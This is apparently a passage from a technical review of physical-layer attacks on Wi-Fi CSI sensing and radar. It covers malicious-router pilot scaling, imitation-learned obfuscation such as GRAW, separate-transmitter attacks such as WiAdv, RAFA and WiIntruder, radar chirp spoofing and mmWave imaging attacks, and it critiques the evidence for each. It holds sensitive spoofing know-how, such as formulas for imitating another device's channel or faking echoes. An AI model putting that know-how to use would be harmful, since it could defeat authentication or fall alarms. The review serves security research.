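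## What can an attacker achieve through the sensing transmitter itself?

A Wi-Fi receiver measures a room using a signal that another device sends. An attacker who controls that device, usually a router, can change the measurement without touching the receiver or synchronising a second transmitter. Researchers have attacked activity recognition, user authentication and localisation this way. Some sent the altered signals by radio, while others applied the changes to recorded or simulated data.

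### Why a scaled pilot scales the CSI

The receiver divides the pilot as it arrived by a stored copy of the original, x. If the transmitter sends αx instead, the estimate on one subcarrier is

Ĥ = (αHx + n)/x = αH + n/x

The noise term doesn't contain α, so halving the pilot halves the CSI but leaves the noise unchanged. This lowers the signal-to-noise ratio of the estimate by 6 dB.

Li and colleagues checked the relationship with two software-defined radios by raising α from 0.5 to 3 on one subcarrier. With the normal pilot, the CSI amplitude was 1.19. At α = 0.5 it was 0.65, compared with 0.60 under exact scaling, and at α = 3 it was 3.59, compared with 3.58.

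A factor α that stays the same from packet to packet can't make an empty room look as if someone were moving in it. Some software also cancels such a factor by subtracting each subcarrier's mean over the recording and dividing by its standard deviation. α multiplies the measured values, their mean and their standard deviation, so it drops out of the result. To mislead this software, the attacker has to change α during the recording.

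### Choosing the label by radio

Li and colleagues looked for one set of factors that would produce a chosen label whatever the user was doing. They adapted the Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation δ by minimising

‖δ‖ + c · max(Z_other − Z_target, −ξ)

Z_target is the model's score for the chosen label, and Z_other is its highest score for any other label. The second term falls as the chosen label's lead grows, until the lead reaches ξ, and c weights success against the perturbation's size. The researchers ran the search over CSI from many activities and added background variation recorded in the empty rooms. They then converted each additive change δ to a factor, (u + δ)/u, where u is the clean CSI value. They limited the perturbation's norm to 5% of the signal's, an SPR of 26 dB, and kept the factors between 0.5 and 3.

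The experiments involved 35 volunteers over three months, in an apartment, in an office and on a balcony. The transmitter and receiver were 2 m apart and exchanged 50 packets a second. While volunteers performed six activities, the transmitter sent pilots designed for each possible label in turn. The table gives the targeted success rates when the attacker knew the model.

| Task | No attack | Digital attack | Over the air |
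|---|---|---|---|
| Activity recognition | 0.58% | Nearly 100% | 90.47% |
| User authentication | 1.02% | 98.63% | 83.83% |

Sending the perturbation by radio lowered the attack's success rate by about 10 percentage points against activity recognition and 15 against authentication, where failed attacks rose from 1.4% to 16.2% of attempts. This matters little to an intruder who can try again, but a similar failure rate would matter to someone who has to hide every fall from an alarm.

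The rates ranged from 88.01% in the office to 91.75% in the apartment for activity recognition, and from 77.9% on the balcony to 89.03% in the office for authentication. However, the researchers had collected training data in all three rooms, so these figures don't measure how the attack would perform in a new room.

Kim and colleagues, who designed the privacy system for household routers, later tested a version of this attack by preparing it on recordings made with a clear path between the devices and applying it to recordings made without one. The perturbation had to be more than 5 dB stronger than the pilot to reduce the classifier to guessing. They had adapted the attack to several antennas and resampled the recordings, so this wasn't an exact repetition, but it suggests that a perturbation prepared in one place may need far more power in another.

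Li and colleagues' attack also depended heavily on knowledge of the model. They computed perturbations on a surrogate, a convolutional network with three convolutional layers, and tried them on other models:

| Victim's model | Targeted success rate |
|---|---|
| Same architecture, trained on other people | 65.98% |
| Convolutional network with two such layers | 49.05% |
| LSTM, a network for sequences | 27.17% |
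| Transformer | 20.01% |

Guessing among six activities would give about 17%, so the attack on the transformer barely worked. The cause was poor transfer rather than a robust model, since an attack designed with access to the transformer's weights succeeded 86.81% of the time over the air. Li and colleagues compare these black-box rates with a white-box rate of 98%, which is closer to their digital results than to their live ones, so the black-box rates are probably digital too. Radio transmission might lower them further.

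Packet loss rose from 14.24% to 16.23% during the attack, or about 100 more lost packets in every 5,000. A user would probably not notice the increase on a link that already loses one packet in seven. The test is weaker evidence about a good link with a fast modulation such as 64-QAM, which tolerates less error in the channel estimate.

### Learning to attack from recent CSI

Kim and colleagues' system, GRAW, must alter the pilots before an activity ends, so it learns to imitate gradient attacks computed from the whole recording.

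The researchers first train a surrogate on labelled CSI from the activities the residents want to hide. The surrogate is a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a sequence forwards and backwards. They then use a one-step gradient attack on it to generate an example perturbation for each complete recording.

They then split the examples into short pieces, each pairing five consecutive CSI measurements with the perturbation that the gradient attack applied at the next step. A second network, called the policy, learns to produce a similar perturbation from the five measurements alone. A third network learns to distinguish the policy's pairs from the original ones, and the policy improves until the third network can no longer do so. This method is called generative adversarial imitation learning.

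Once the system is running, the router estimates the CSI from packets it receives from the device. The policy proposes a change for each receiving antenna, and a projection combines these into a single change to the pilot. The last step, which adjusts the strength, can use only the average so far, but over a whole activity the result differed from the intended perturbation by less than 5% on average.

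Ordinary reinforcement learning would need a reward after each attempt, such as the victim's loss of accuracy, which the router can't observe. Behavioural cloning, a simpler method, trains a network to copy the examples directly, but it worked less well in unfamiliar conditions. When the researchers trained cloning and GRAW on recordings without a clear path and tested them on recordings with one, cloning needed 6 dB more perturbation to reach an ASR of 75%.

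Kim and colleagues describe GRAW as "zero-knowledge" because it needs no information about the victim's model, sampling rate or time window, but it does need labelled recordings of the activities. Residents would also have to switch GRAW on themselves, because the router cannot reliably detect that a device is tracking them.

### What GRAW achieved on recorded data

Most of the evidence comes from emulation on recorded CSI. The researchers used two public data sets and one of their own, which together cover 42 people and five environments. In the worst case, GRAW needed 1.6 dB more perturbation than the digital attacks to reach an ASR of 50%, and 1.9 dB more to reach 80%. These differences correspond to 45% and 55% more energy, if their amplitude-based ratio is read in the usual way. That is a small increase for an attacker who can't edit the receiver's data and has only past measurements.

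The digital attacks in this comparison were fairly weak, though, because all three used one-step gradients computed on a surrogate. An attacker with the victim's weights and a stronger method, such as projected gradient descent, would probably have needed less perturbation. The 1.6 and 1.9 dB are therefore the extra perturbation needed when this kind of attack moves from the receiver to the router, and the gap to the best digital attack is probably larger.

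On one public data set, GRAW needed 2 dB less perturbation than the next best attack from the router to reach 50% ASR, and 11 dB less to reach 80%. It was also the only one of these attacks that reduced all seven types of classifier, including a random forest and a transformer, to the accuracy of random guessing, although its surrogate was an LSTM.

GRAW's effect varied widely between activities. At an SPR of about 3 dB, one classifier recognised almost no falls but many instances of running. In the researchers' own data set, the classifier labelled most of the altered recordings as "turn". GRAW doesn't let the residents choose what the tracker reports.

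### The live test

Kim and colleagues also ran GRAW in real time on two software-defined radios with two antennas each, in the setting where they had recorded their own data. As the perturbation grew, the attack success rate followed a similar trend to the one in emulation. At a perturbation-to-signal ratio of −4 dB (a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 4 dB, if the term has its usual meaning), the attack success rate exceeded 50% and 99.7% of packets arrived correctly.

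At an ASR of 50%, a classifier that starts at 93% accuracy is still right about 46% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five activities. The live system needed an SPR of 2 dB to reduce accuracy to the level of guessing.

The measured bit error rates seem too high for so many packets to arrive intact. Each packet contained 8,000 bits, and the last column shows how many packets would have no errors if the wrong bits were spread evenly.

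| SPR | Bit error rate | Packets received correctly | Expected with evenly spread errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 dB | 0.03% | 99.7% | 9% |
| 3 dB | 0.06% | 96.3% | 0.8% |

This happens because the errors come in bursts. The receiver decodes a whole packet with the channel estimate from its pilot, so one bad estimate can corrupt thousands of bits while the next packet arrives intact. In the worst packets, between 3,700 and 4,000 bits were wrong, about as many as random guessing would produce. Not every lost packet can have been that bad. If both measurements cover the same packets, lost packets averaged about 800 wrong bits at 4 dB and only 130 at 3 dB.

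For ordinary traffic, a few ruined packets are better than errors in most of them, because the router can resend the lost ones. The two figures above come from a mode in which the antennas carry separate data streams. The researchers report that when the antennas carried the same data together, packets stayed reliable at an SPR of −2 dB. That allows a perturbation strong enough to make the tracker no better than guessing, but the router loses the extra speed of separate streams.

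The computation isn't an obstacle, since the researchers estimate that it would use about 0.1 W on a typical router's processor. Access to the pilot is a harder problem, because commodity Wi-Fi chips don't let users change it. Kim and colleagues note that open-source router software such as OpenWRT and DD-WRT doesn't either, and they expect that chip and router makers would have to build GRAW into their products.

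The same restriction applies to Li and colleagues' threat model, in which an attacker installs malicious firmware on a router, perhaps disguised as a customised version of OpenWRT. Their experiments also used software-defined radios, so they showed that altered pilots work over the air, but not that an attacker could make an ordinary router send them.

### Misleading a localisation system

The attack on Wi-Fi localisation by Xiao and colleagues does little damage to communication because it scales the data along with the pilot. It does weaken the signal slightly on some subcarriers. Their smallest scaling factor, 0.85, reduces a subcarrier's energy by 28%, or 1.4 dB.

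When the researchers transmitted the altered packets, the targeted success rate was 65.7% on one network and 77.5% on the other. The average, 71.6%, is 1.4 percentage points below the 73.0% for recorded CSI, but the two experiments differed in more than transmission, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of transmission.

Shankar and Chakraborty report a median position error of about 7 m, though they didn't transmit their perturbations. Two random points in their 13.5 by 11 m room are about 6.4 m apart on average, so the eavesdropper's estimates were about as far off as random guesses. The method doesn't need the weights of the eavesdropper's model, but it does need the model's outputs, which a real eavesdropper would have no reason to share.

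A receiver with several antennas can undo this kind of attack. Stephan, Euchner and ten Brink (2025), in *CSI Obfuscation*, studied a transmitter with one antenna that multiplies its signal by a random factor v on each subcarrier to hide its position. Antenna m then measures v·h_m instead of its true channel h_m. The receiver searches for the frequency pattern that its antennas have most in common, which is v times a part shared by all the channels, θ. Dividing by this pattern gives

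v·h_m / (v·θ) = h_m / θ

and v disappears. What remains still differs from place to place, so a network trained on these ratios can locate the device.

The researchers tested this in software on channels measured in an industrial building. The table gives the mean position error.

| Receiving antennas | Normal signal | Randomised signal | Randomised signal, common pattern removed |
|---|---|---|---|
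| 32, in four arrays | 0.12 m | 3.21 m | 0.11 m |
| 8, in one array | 0.27 m | 4.56 m | 0.61 m |
| 4, one from each array | 0.34 m | 7.01 m | 0.57 m |

The cancellation doesn't depend on the values of v, so it should work on computed factors as well as random ones. A localisation network trained on such ratios would probably resist Xiao and colleagues' attack, although their access point had only two antennas, fewer than in any of these tests.

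Stephan and colleagues expect transmitters with several antennas to be harder to locate, because they can aim their signals. When they do, the receiving antennas no longer share a single factor v that the receiver could cancel.

### Hiding how someone moves

Movement also changes the frequency of a reflected signal, an effect called the Doppler shift. A walking person's arms, legs and torso move at different speeds, so they produce different shifts. Together these shifts form a micro-Doppler signature, which software can plot as a spectrogram and use to recognise the activity.

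Argyriou (2023), in *Obfuscation of Human Micro-Doppler Signatures in Passive Wireless RADAR*, proposed hiding the signature by adding frequency variations to the transmitted Wi-Fi signal. The evaluation used models of human reflections, not people. Loupa, Argyriou and Liu (2025), in *The micro-Doppler Attack Against AI-based Human Activity Classification from Wireless Signals*, tested a related method against a neural network, also entirely in simulation. Their transmitter multiplies subcarrier k in frame m by

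exp(j2π f m T) · exp(−j2π f_k R/c)

where T is the time step between frames in their model, f_k the subcarrier's frequency and c the speed of light. Every reflection then appears to have an additional Doppler shift f and to have travelled an additional distance R. The factor stays the same throughout a frame, so the intended receiver treats it as part of the channel and can still decode the data.

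Without an attack, the network was 88.5% accurate at recognising a pedestrian, a cyclist or one of the three possible pairs. With a constant shift of 100 Hz and an added distance of 50 m, its accuracy averaged about 22%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. When the transmitter used new random values for every frame, the average fell to about 13%. The abstract's figure of less than 10% fits single pedestrians and cyclists, which the network recognised at most 0.5% of the time, but not pairs of cyclists, which it recognised 36% of the time.

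A real receiver might remove much of this effect. A constant frequency shift looks the same as a mismatch between the two devices' oscillators, which receivers routinely correct and which the simulation leaves out. Random shifts are harder to correct, but the direct signal from the transmitter carries the same shifts as the reflections, so a receiver that can separate the two could use the direct signal as a reference. Both kinds of shift change only the phase, so sensing software that uses only the amplitude of each subcarrier would receive the same input with or without the attack.

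### What does control of the source prove?

An attacker who can change the pilot without limit can imitate another device's channel without exploiting a weakness in the neural network. If the attacker's channel to the receiver is H_a and the other device's is H_v, the attacker sends the pilot multiplied by H_v/H_a, and the receiver computes H_v. Even a perfect classifier would accept the result, because it is the CSI that the other device would have produced.

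*Beamforming Feedback as a Novel Attack Surface for Wi-Fi Physical-Layer Security* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker could find H_v. A Wi-Fi device regularly sends the router an unencrypted, compressed description of the channel so that the router can aim its signal. An eavesdropper can use this description to reconstruct the CSI that the device measures. If the device has one antenna, the CSI amplitude for each router antenna is the corresponding amplitude in the description multiplied by the overall channel strength, which the eavesdropper estimates from a reported average.

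The attack targets systems that use CSI to authenticate devices or people, or to generate secret keys. Zhang and colleagues report that it succeeds over 93% of the time in one attempt against single-antenna devices, and 73% of the time within five attempts against multi-antenna devices. For authentication, they assume that the attacker can use a software-defined radio to shape its signal so that the verifier computes the reconstructed CSI.

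An attacker who controls the transmitter can therefore succeed even if the model has no flaw. The size of the perturbation helps to show whether control of the transmitter or a flaw in the model explains the success. Li and colleagues obtained the label they wanted about 90% of the time under a limit of 26 dB, which is strong evidence that their classifier was sensitive to small, well-chosen changes. GRAW's live results, at around 4 dB and with no comparison to random noise, mainly show that a router can disrupt sensing in real time while most packets still get through.

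The live results also come from the easiest position for a physical attack, because the perturbation shares the signal's path, oscillator and timing. An attacker with a separate transmitter may suffer larger losses than the modest ones in Li and colleagues' experiments.

How much an attacker gains depends on who controls the router and why. A criminal who has taken over a router could already stop the sensing by sending no packets, so an untargeted attack adds little except that the failure is less obvious. A targeted attack adds much more, because it can unlock a door or make a fall look like someone sitting down. Residents who alter the pilots to stop a tracker also affect every other device that uses those pilots for sensing, so a fall alarm that relies on the same packets could fail too.

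## What can an attacker achieve from a separate transmitter?

An attacker who doesn't control the router can place a second transmitter nearby. Its signal takes a different path to the receiver from the router's signal, so the attacker has little control over its phase on arrival. Between 2021 and 2024, researchers built four Wi-Fi attacks of this kind on real radios and dealt with the phase in different ways.

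*IS-WARS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) disturbs Wi-Fi with ZigBee, a low-power protocol for smart-home devices that shares the 2.4 GHz band. *WiAdv* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2022) copies the victim's signal so that the copy resembles a reflection off a moving hand. *RAFA* (Liu and colleagues) estimates the attacker's channel by listening to the router. *WiIntruder* (Cao and colleagues) relies on the same kind of estimate and uses one perturbation against several sensing tasks.

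| System | Target | Attacker's equipment | Rooms and people | Live result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IS-WARS | Five activities | ZigBee boards | 1 room, 10 people | Accuracy fell from 93% to 53% |
| WiAdv | Six gestures | Radio cabled to the victim's transmitter | 3 rooms, 15 people | Chosen label 70–74% of the time |
| RAFA | Channel prediction and device localisation | Radio with one antenna | 1 laboratory | Channel predictions 4.1 dB worse; localisation only simulated |
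| WiIntruder | Gestures, breathing, authentication, localisation | Radio with one antenna | 2 rooms, number of people not given | Accuracy fell by 65 to 80 points |

### Imitating a reflection

A moving hand gives its reflection a Doppler shift. At 5.7 GHz, a path that shortens by 1.6 m each second produces a shift of 30 Hz. A relay can produce the same shift without any movement. It receives the legitimate signal, changes its phase by

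θ(t) = 2πft

and sends it on, where f is the shift the attacker wants. To the receiver, the copy is one more reflection. The unknown phase that the relay's path adds does no harm, because the shift depends on how fast the phase changes and not on its starting value. Timing is also easier than for other separate transmitters, since the relay forwards the real pilot after a delay of about 100 nanoseconds.

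Zhou and colleagues attacked Widar3.0, which uses six receivers to tell six gestures apart. Its software has no usable gradient, so they tested simulated signals on it and used only the label and confidence it returned. Their simpler attack applies a constant frequency shift of up to 60 Hz in either direction and needs at most 20 tries. The other attack varies the shift during the gesture and needs about 53 tries. On recorded gestures, the constant shift worked for 19 of the 30 possible ways to pass off one gesture as another, and the changing shift worked for 28.

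An early version of the changing attack also found solutions for most of the 30 combinations, but it succeeded only 26% of the time on live signals. The shift changed so often that neighbouring values blurred together. A version that held each shift longer reached 74% in the same comparison.

In the full live test, the average success rate was 73.6% with a constant shift and 70.4% with a changing one. These averages leave out the combinations for which the search found nothing, and counting those as failures lowers the rates to about 47% and 66%. When nobody was making a gesture, the attacks produced the chosen label 77% and 75% of the time.

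The team had no full-duplex radio, which can receive and transmit on the same frequency at once, so they connected the attacking radio to the victim's transmitter by cable and delayed its signal by 100 nanoseconds. This made the attacker's job easier, because the cable provided a shared clock and a clean copy of the signal. A real relay would have to cancel its own much stronger transmission to hear the victim's.

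Zhou and colleagues consider an attack through a wall feasible, citing losses of about 20 dB for concrete. They didn't test this, and with a relay outside the room, the signal would incur the loss twice, on the way to the relay and on the way back.

### Listening to the router

RAFA generates its own perturbation, so it has to account for how the channel will change that signal. It estimates the channel from the router's packets, which it overhears, and assumes that the channel is the same in the opposite direction. It can't time its transmission to the victim's pilot, so it sends the perturbation repeatedly, which means that a delay changes only the phases. Training uses expectation over transformation, with ten random combinations of delay, phase and noise at each step.

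Liu and colleagues tested RAFA on two systems. FIRE predicts the channel from a base station to a phone, which helps the base station aim its signal, and DLoc locates a device using CSI from 16 antennas on four routers. Only the attack on FIRE went over the air, in a 10 by 7 m laboratory with the client at 16 positions. The perturbation had 4.7% of the signal's power, an SPR of 13 dB, and it lowered the signal-to-noise ratio of FIRE's predictions by an average of 4.1 dB, from 17.8 dB.

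The DLoc experiment used recorded data and a simulation of the attacker's channel. At an SPR of about 3 dB, the median position error rose from 1.04 m to 1.75 m.

The two systems were sensitive to different radio effects. When the attacker ignored the channel, the damage to FIRE fell by 59.5%, but ignoring timing and frequency errors reduced it by only 7.5%. The researchers think this difference is small because FIRE already corrects some of those errors. Timing and frequency errors mattered most for DLoc, where ignoring them reduced the attack's effect by 73.4%. Four routers receive the perturbation, each with a different misalignment, so an attack that doesn't allow for these misalignments has more ways to fail.

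The attacker's knowledge of the model made little difference. In a simulation, a perturbation computed on the real model did about 6.2 dB of damage to FIRE, and one computed on a surrogate did 0.5 dB less. But the surrogate came from the same model family and was trained on data from the same laboratory. Knowing the exact input made more difference, raising the simulated damage from 7.8 dB to 11 dB at a looser budget.

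Speed is a serious limitation. RAFA took 13 seconds on average to compute one perturbation against FIRE, while CSI can go out of date in about 20 milliseconds when someone is walking. The live test avoided this problem because the attacker and the base station stayed in place and only the client moved. In a busy room, the perturbation would still match the attacker's channel only if people hardly affected the path between the attacker and the base station.

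### One perturbation for several tasks

WiIntruder's attacker doesn't know the victim's model and may not know what the model senses. Cao and colleagues designed the perturbation on three models, for gestures, breathing rate and user authentication. They then attacked four others, including a localisation system, although they had used no localisation model or data in the design.

The method starts by separating two kinds of features inside the three known models. Some respond to what the user is doing, and other models for the same task probably rely on something similar. The rest are peculiar to one model, so disturbing them is unlikely to help against another. The researchers estimate each feature's importance from the losses recorded during training. In simplified form, they then look for the perturbation p that maximises

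Σ |F_i(H + G·p) − F_i(H)| / Δ_i

where F_i is a feature, Δ_i its importance and G the attacker's channel, including timing errors. The aim is to disturb the important features most. However, dividing by Δ_i gives those features less weight in the sum, so either the formula or the description is probably mistaken.

A particle swarm then searches for one value per subcarrier. After up to 1,000 rounds, 100 candidates remain, and the researchers keep the most robust one.

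Finally, a generative network produces variants of the winning perturbation, and the attacker switches between them every 0.2 seconds because a single repeated pattern would be easy to recognise and remove. The variants varied over ten times as much as repeated transmissions of one perturbation, and their effect on the four tasks differed from the original's by only 0.8 to 2.1 points.

The next table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell on each task, and how much of that drop disappeared when the researchers switched off one part of the method.

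| Task | Full attack | Lost without feature weighting | Lost without allowance for distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gesture recognition | 79.6 | 24.9 | 58.1 |
| Breathing state | 65.2 | 15.7 | 34.8 |
| User authentication | 68.3 | 32.5 | 39.5 |
| Localisation | 78.4 | 22.6 | 60.4 |

The two parts overlap, so their contributions don't add up to the total. Allowing for distortion mattered more in every task. Varying the pattern added no damage, and its benefit is harder to judge because the researchers didn't report whether it helped the attack evade a detector. Models they retrained on examples of the perturbations recognised them over 97% of the time.

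Under the full attack, the 15-gesture recognition system was right only 9.2% of the time, close to the 6.7% expected from guessing. Results in the meeting room and the office differed by less than one percentage point. But the researchers had trained the victims' models in both rooms, and the attacker could measure the channel in each, so the similar results don't show that a perturbation prepared in one room would work in another.

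### Adversarial effect or jamming?

The adversarial effect is the damage a perturbation does beyond what noise of the same power at the receiver would do. None of the four studies made exactly this comparison on live signals.

IS-WARS is the closest to ordinary interference. Its attacker adjusts the ZigBee device's power and position while monitoring the CSI, looking for a setting that disturbs it but leaves packets readable. The attacker doesn't use the classifier in this search. The resulting accuracy is 53%, compared with 20% for random guessing among five activities, though Huang and colleagues describe it as close to random guessing.

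They did compare the attacker with a second ZigBee device that was simply sending its own traffic.

| Interference | Packets received | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% | 93% |
| Ordinary ZigBee device | 49.1% | 76% |
| Attacker | 84.1% | 53% |
| Both | 47.4% | 59% |

The attacker did more damage to sensing and much less to communication. This is partly because a Wi-Fi receiver discards packets it can't decode, so they never reach the classifier. Strong interference makes the worst-affected packets undecodable, while weaker interference lets them through with distorted CSI. That may also be why accuracy was slightly higher with both devices than with the attacker alone.

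However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attacker's strategy, because the ordinary device used a different channel and a range of power levels, and the two devices' power at the receiver may not have matched. The results show that well-chosen interference can disrupt sensing without cutting the connection, but they don't show that the interference exploits a weakness specific to neural networks.

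Huang and colleagues also moved the attacking device at 2 cm per second, hoping that the Doppler shift would strengthen the attack. That speed shifts a 2.4 GHz signal by only 0.16 Hz, whereas oscillators that differ by one part in a million shift it by 2,400 Hz. Any benefit from moving more likely came from the change in position.

WiAdv didn't test plain noise as a control either, but its targeted results rule out plain jamming as the main explanation. If an attacker transmitted the same noise whatever the target label, the success rates for a given gesture's five wrong labels would add up to at most 100%, so they would average at most 20%. Zhou and colleagues' changing attack reached about 66% over all 30 combinations of gesture and target label, even with the missing ones counted as failures.

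Fooling a classifier with a copied gesture doesn't prove that the classifier is at fault, because a good enough copy should fool even a perfect one. But one example suggests that the copies weren't that good. Widar3.0 labelled a signal as "pushing and pulling" although its frequency shifts matched something that moved away for half a second and then stopped. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the classifier's decisions don't fully follow the physics of movement, which gives an attacker more options than accurate imitation alone would.

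RAFA has the best noise control of the four. In the live test on FIRE, Gaussian noise did a little under half as much damage as the crafted perturbation. But Liu and colleagues limited both to the same peak value and did not match their power. RAFA's perturbation had about the maximum power that limit allows. If the researchers scaled the noise until the largest of, say, 50 values reached the limit, the noise would typically have had 6 or 7 dB less power, which may account for some of the difference in damage.

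The simulated attack on DLoc gives a clearer result. RAFA increased the median error by 71 cm, and Gaussian noise increased it by 8 cm (the paper's introduction gives 2 cm). A difference of 6 or 7 dB is a factor of four or five in power, which probably isn't enough to explain a ninefold difference in added error.

Liu and colleagues also tried a universal perturbation designed for the model but not for the radio channel. It did no better than noise against either system, because the separate path to the receiver distorted it.

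The evidence for an adversarial effect is weaker for WiIntruder. Cao and colleagues show in plots that a random perturbation distorts the signals and features less than the optimised one does, but they don't report how accurate the models were under random perturbations. They limit each value of the perturbation to the largest variation that the user's movement causes, so the perturbation may be as strong as the motion that the software is meant to measure. Random noise that strong might also do considerable damage.

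WiIntruder's training also didn't account for phase drift between packets. A perturbation that depended on precise phases should lose most of its effect when they drift, but WiIntruder's didn't.

By contrast, the large benefit of allowing for distortion suggests that the design mattered. But the candidates that best withstand random phases may simply use more of the permitted power, and the study doesn't report average power. When the attack didn't allow for distortion, accuracy still fell by roughly 18 to 30 points, which may be close to the drop that plain interference of this strength would cause.

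### Lost packets and missing ratios

Shahriar and colleagues say that perturbing CSI can mislead models without affecting communication. There is little evidence that this holds for separate transmitters. Only Huang and colleagues measured packet delivery, and their attacker raised packet loss from 12.4% to 15.9%. Liu and colleagues calculate that the damage to FIRE's predictions would reduce the data rate by 27%, but this reduction is the purpose of the attack, not a side effect.

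RAFA may also cause packet loss, because it transmits continuously and its perturbation falls on the data as well as the pilot. At an SPR of 13 dB, the typical error would exceed what 64-QAM can tolerate, so a fast link would have to switch to a slower modulation.

| System | Strength reported | SPR at the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| IS-WARS | ZigBee interference levels from −18 to 0 dBm | Not reported |
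| WiAdv | Attacker transmits 10 dB below the victim | Not reported |
| RAFA, live | Largest value 20% of average signal amplitude | 13 dB |
| RAFA, simulated localisation | Largest value 50% of average signal amplitude | 3 dB |
| WiIntruder | Each value limited to the variation caused by movement | Not reported |

WiAdv's figure would equal an SPR of 10 dB if both signals weakened equally on the way to the receivers, but they travelled different distances. The success rate dropped significantly when the attacker transmitted at 20 dB below the victim's power. If a moving hand reflects 1% of the signal's energy, the relayed copy at that power would be about as strong as the hand's reflection. This fits Zhou and colleagues' explanation that the copy has to drown out the real movement.

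Without an SPR at the receiver, readers cannot calculate how much power these attackers would need at another distance, or tell whether WiIntruder did more damage than IS-WARS because of a better method or a stronger signal. The different targets make comparison even harder. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes raised a similar objection in the first version of their benchmark, *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi Sensing* (2025). They list WiAdv and a newer system, Wi-Spoof (2025), among robustness studies that often cover only particular models or types of attack and lack standardised evaluation.

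Without the missing ratios, we also can't tell how much harder it is to attack over a separate path. Li and colleagues' altered pilots produced the attacker's chosen label about 90% of the time under a 26 dB limit, while WiAdv's relay did so about 70% of the time with a signal that was probably much stronger. The relay attack seems harder, but the two studies used different classifiers and neither tried the other's method, so the difference can't be given in decibels.

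## What do attacks on radar and attacks with reflecting surfaces show?

An attacker has to either send a signal that the radar processes as an echo or place an object in the scene that changes the real echoes, because a radar has no pilot signal to alter. Reflecting objects also work against Wi-Fi sensing, where researchers have used them to imitate recorded human movement.

### Passing for an echo

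A chirp radar detects an echo as a steady tone, because the echo and the outgoing chirp rise in frequency at the same rate. *BlueFMCW* (2020), which proposes random frequency hopping as a defence, explains that a signal from another source also produces a steady tone if it rises at the same rate, so the radar detects an object that isn't there.

The attacker's chirp must match the radar's very closely. The radar that Akinwale, Gao and colleagues used in *Practical Reflection Manipulation on mmWave-Based Physical Intrusion Detection* sweeps 500 MHz in 25.6 microseconds and divides distance into cells 30 cm deep. A chirp that arrived 2 nanoseconds late would put the false object one cell too far away. A frequency error of 39 kHz, less than one part in a million at 61 GHz, would also move it by one cell. If the slope were wrong by 1%, the tone would drift across 128 cells and its peak would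 fall by about 21 dB. To fake a steady speed, the attacker must also change the phase by the right amount from each chirp to the next.

Power is less of a problem, because an echo weakens on the way out and again on the way back, while the attacker's signal makes only one trip. With equal power and antennas, and the attacker as far away as the real object, the attacker's signal is stronger than the echo by a factor of

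4πd²/σ

where d is the distance and σ the object's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects. For a person with a cross-section of 1 m², the advantage is about 20 dB at 3 m and 40 dB at 30 m.

In *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, Komissarov and Wool (2021) used a software-defined radio to fake an object's distance and speed together, so that it seemed to move like a real vehicle. In *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing*, Ordean and Garcia (2022) first synchronised the attacker with the victim by cable. They then attacked 77 GHz car radars wirelessly without synchronisation and made them detect moving objects that didn't exist. Han and colleagues describe two other attacks, MadRadar and mmSpoof. MadRadar estimates an unknown radar's settings in real time and can add, remove or move objects. mmSpoof used an active reflecting array to deceive commercial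 car radars from more than 100 m away.

These attacks deceive the radar's ordinary signal processing, whether or not a neural network uses the result. Small perturbations aimed at a network are harder to deliver. Zhou, Yu and colleagues note in *Corruption Robustness Analysis of Radar Micro-Doppler Classification for Human Activity Recognition* that the complex processing in real radars makes attacks on the data difficult.

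### Changing a millimetre-wave image

Airport scanners use millimetre waves to image objects under clothing. In *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks*, Dorje, Madden and colleagues (2026) studied whether a nearby transmitter could hide an object from such a scanner or make a different object appear in its place.

They used two commercial Texas Instruments radars. One moved across a square of 25 by 25 cm and measured echoes at 31,250 positions, from which software could reconstruct an image of an object 23 cm away. The other sat near the object and transmitted towards the first. To isolate the second radar's signal, the researchers measured the scene with and without the attack, matched the two measurements in strength and timing, and subtracted one from the other. They collected about 40,000 attack waveforms this way, and often needed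 many trials to get a usable one. The low-cost radars couldn't provide the synchronisation that a full attack needs, and a single image could take hours to scan.

The attacks on the images were therefore simulations that used the measured data. At each position ℓ, the simulated attacker sends a copy of the radar's chirp, shifted in frequency so that it seems to come from the object's distance, and multiplies it by a complex number w_ℓ. The attacker chooses these numbers to minimise

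‖image under attack − chosen image‖² + λ‖w‖²

where λ sets how heavily to penalise power. The calculation assumes that the attacker knows the scanner's positions, timing and received signals.

Dorje and colleagues state the budget as attack power divided by sensing power, so a ratio of 0.1 puts the attack 10 dB below the sensing signal. The sensing power is that of the waveform the radar sends. The echo is much weaker, so the SPR at the receiver isn't 10 dB. They tested five classical algorithms and five that use neural networks. The table averages their results. A similarity of 1 means that the scanner produced exactly the image the attacker wanted.

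| Attacker's goal | Algorithms | Power ratio, no limit | Similarity, no limit | Similarity, ratio of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank image | Classical | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Blank image | Neural network | 4.6 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Different object | Classical | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Different object | Neural network | 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.69 |

The neural networks resisted the attacks better, which surprised the researchers. However, three of the five worked only on simulated scans, so the two groups of algorithms weren't tested on the same data. The 0.69 in the last row also makes the attack look more successful than it was, because those images were still more similar to the true object (0.74).

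Random values of w also produced blank images, but at a power ratio of 10, so this test doesn't show what noise would do at the power of the optimised attacks. The object swaps are better evidence of control, since noise wouldn't produce a chosen object.

Hiding an object requires extremely precise phase. With back-projection, the simplest of the classical algorithms, a blank image means that the attack has cancelled the part of the echo that the algorithm uses. The attack then needs as much energy as that part, an SPR of about 0 dB. If its phase is wrong by θ, the remainder has an amplitude of

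2 sin(θ/2)

times the original. At 60° the remainder is as strong as the echo was, so the attack has achieved nothing. At 77 GHz, 60° corresponds to an error of 0.65 mm in the length of the attacker's path. Removing 99% of the echo's energy would require an accuracy of 0.06 mm at thousands of positions. The recorded waveforms show that a second radar can insert a false target into the measurement, but not that it can control the phase this well throughout a scan.

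### Misleading a radar that recognises jamming

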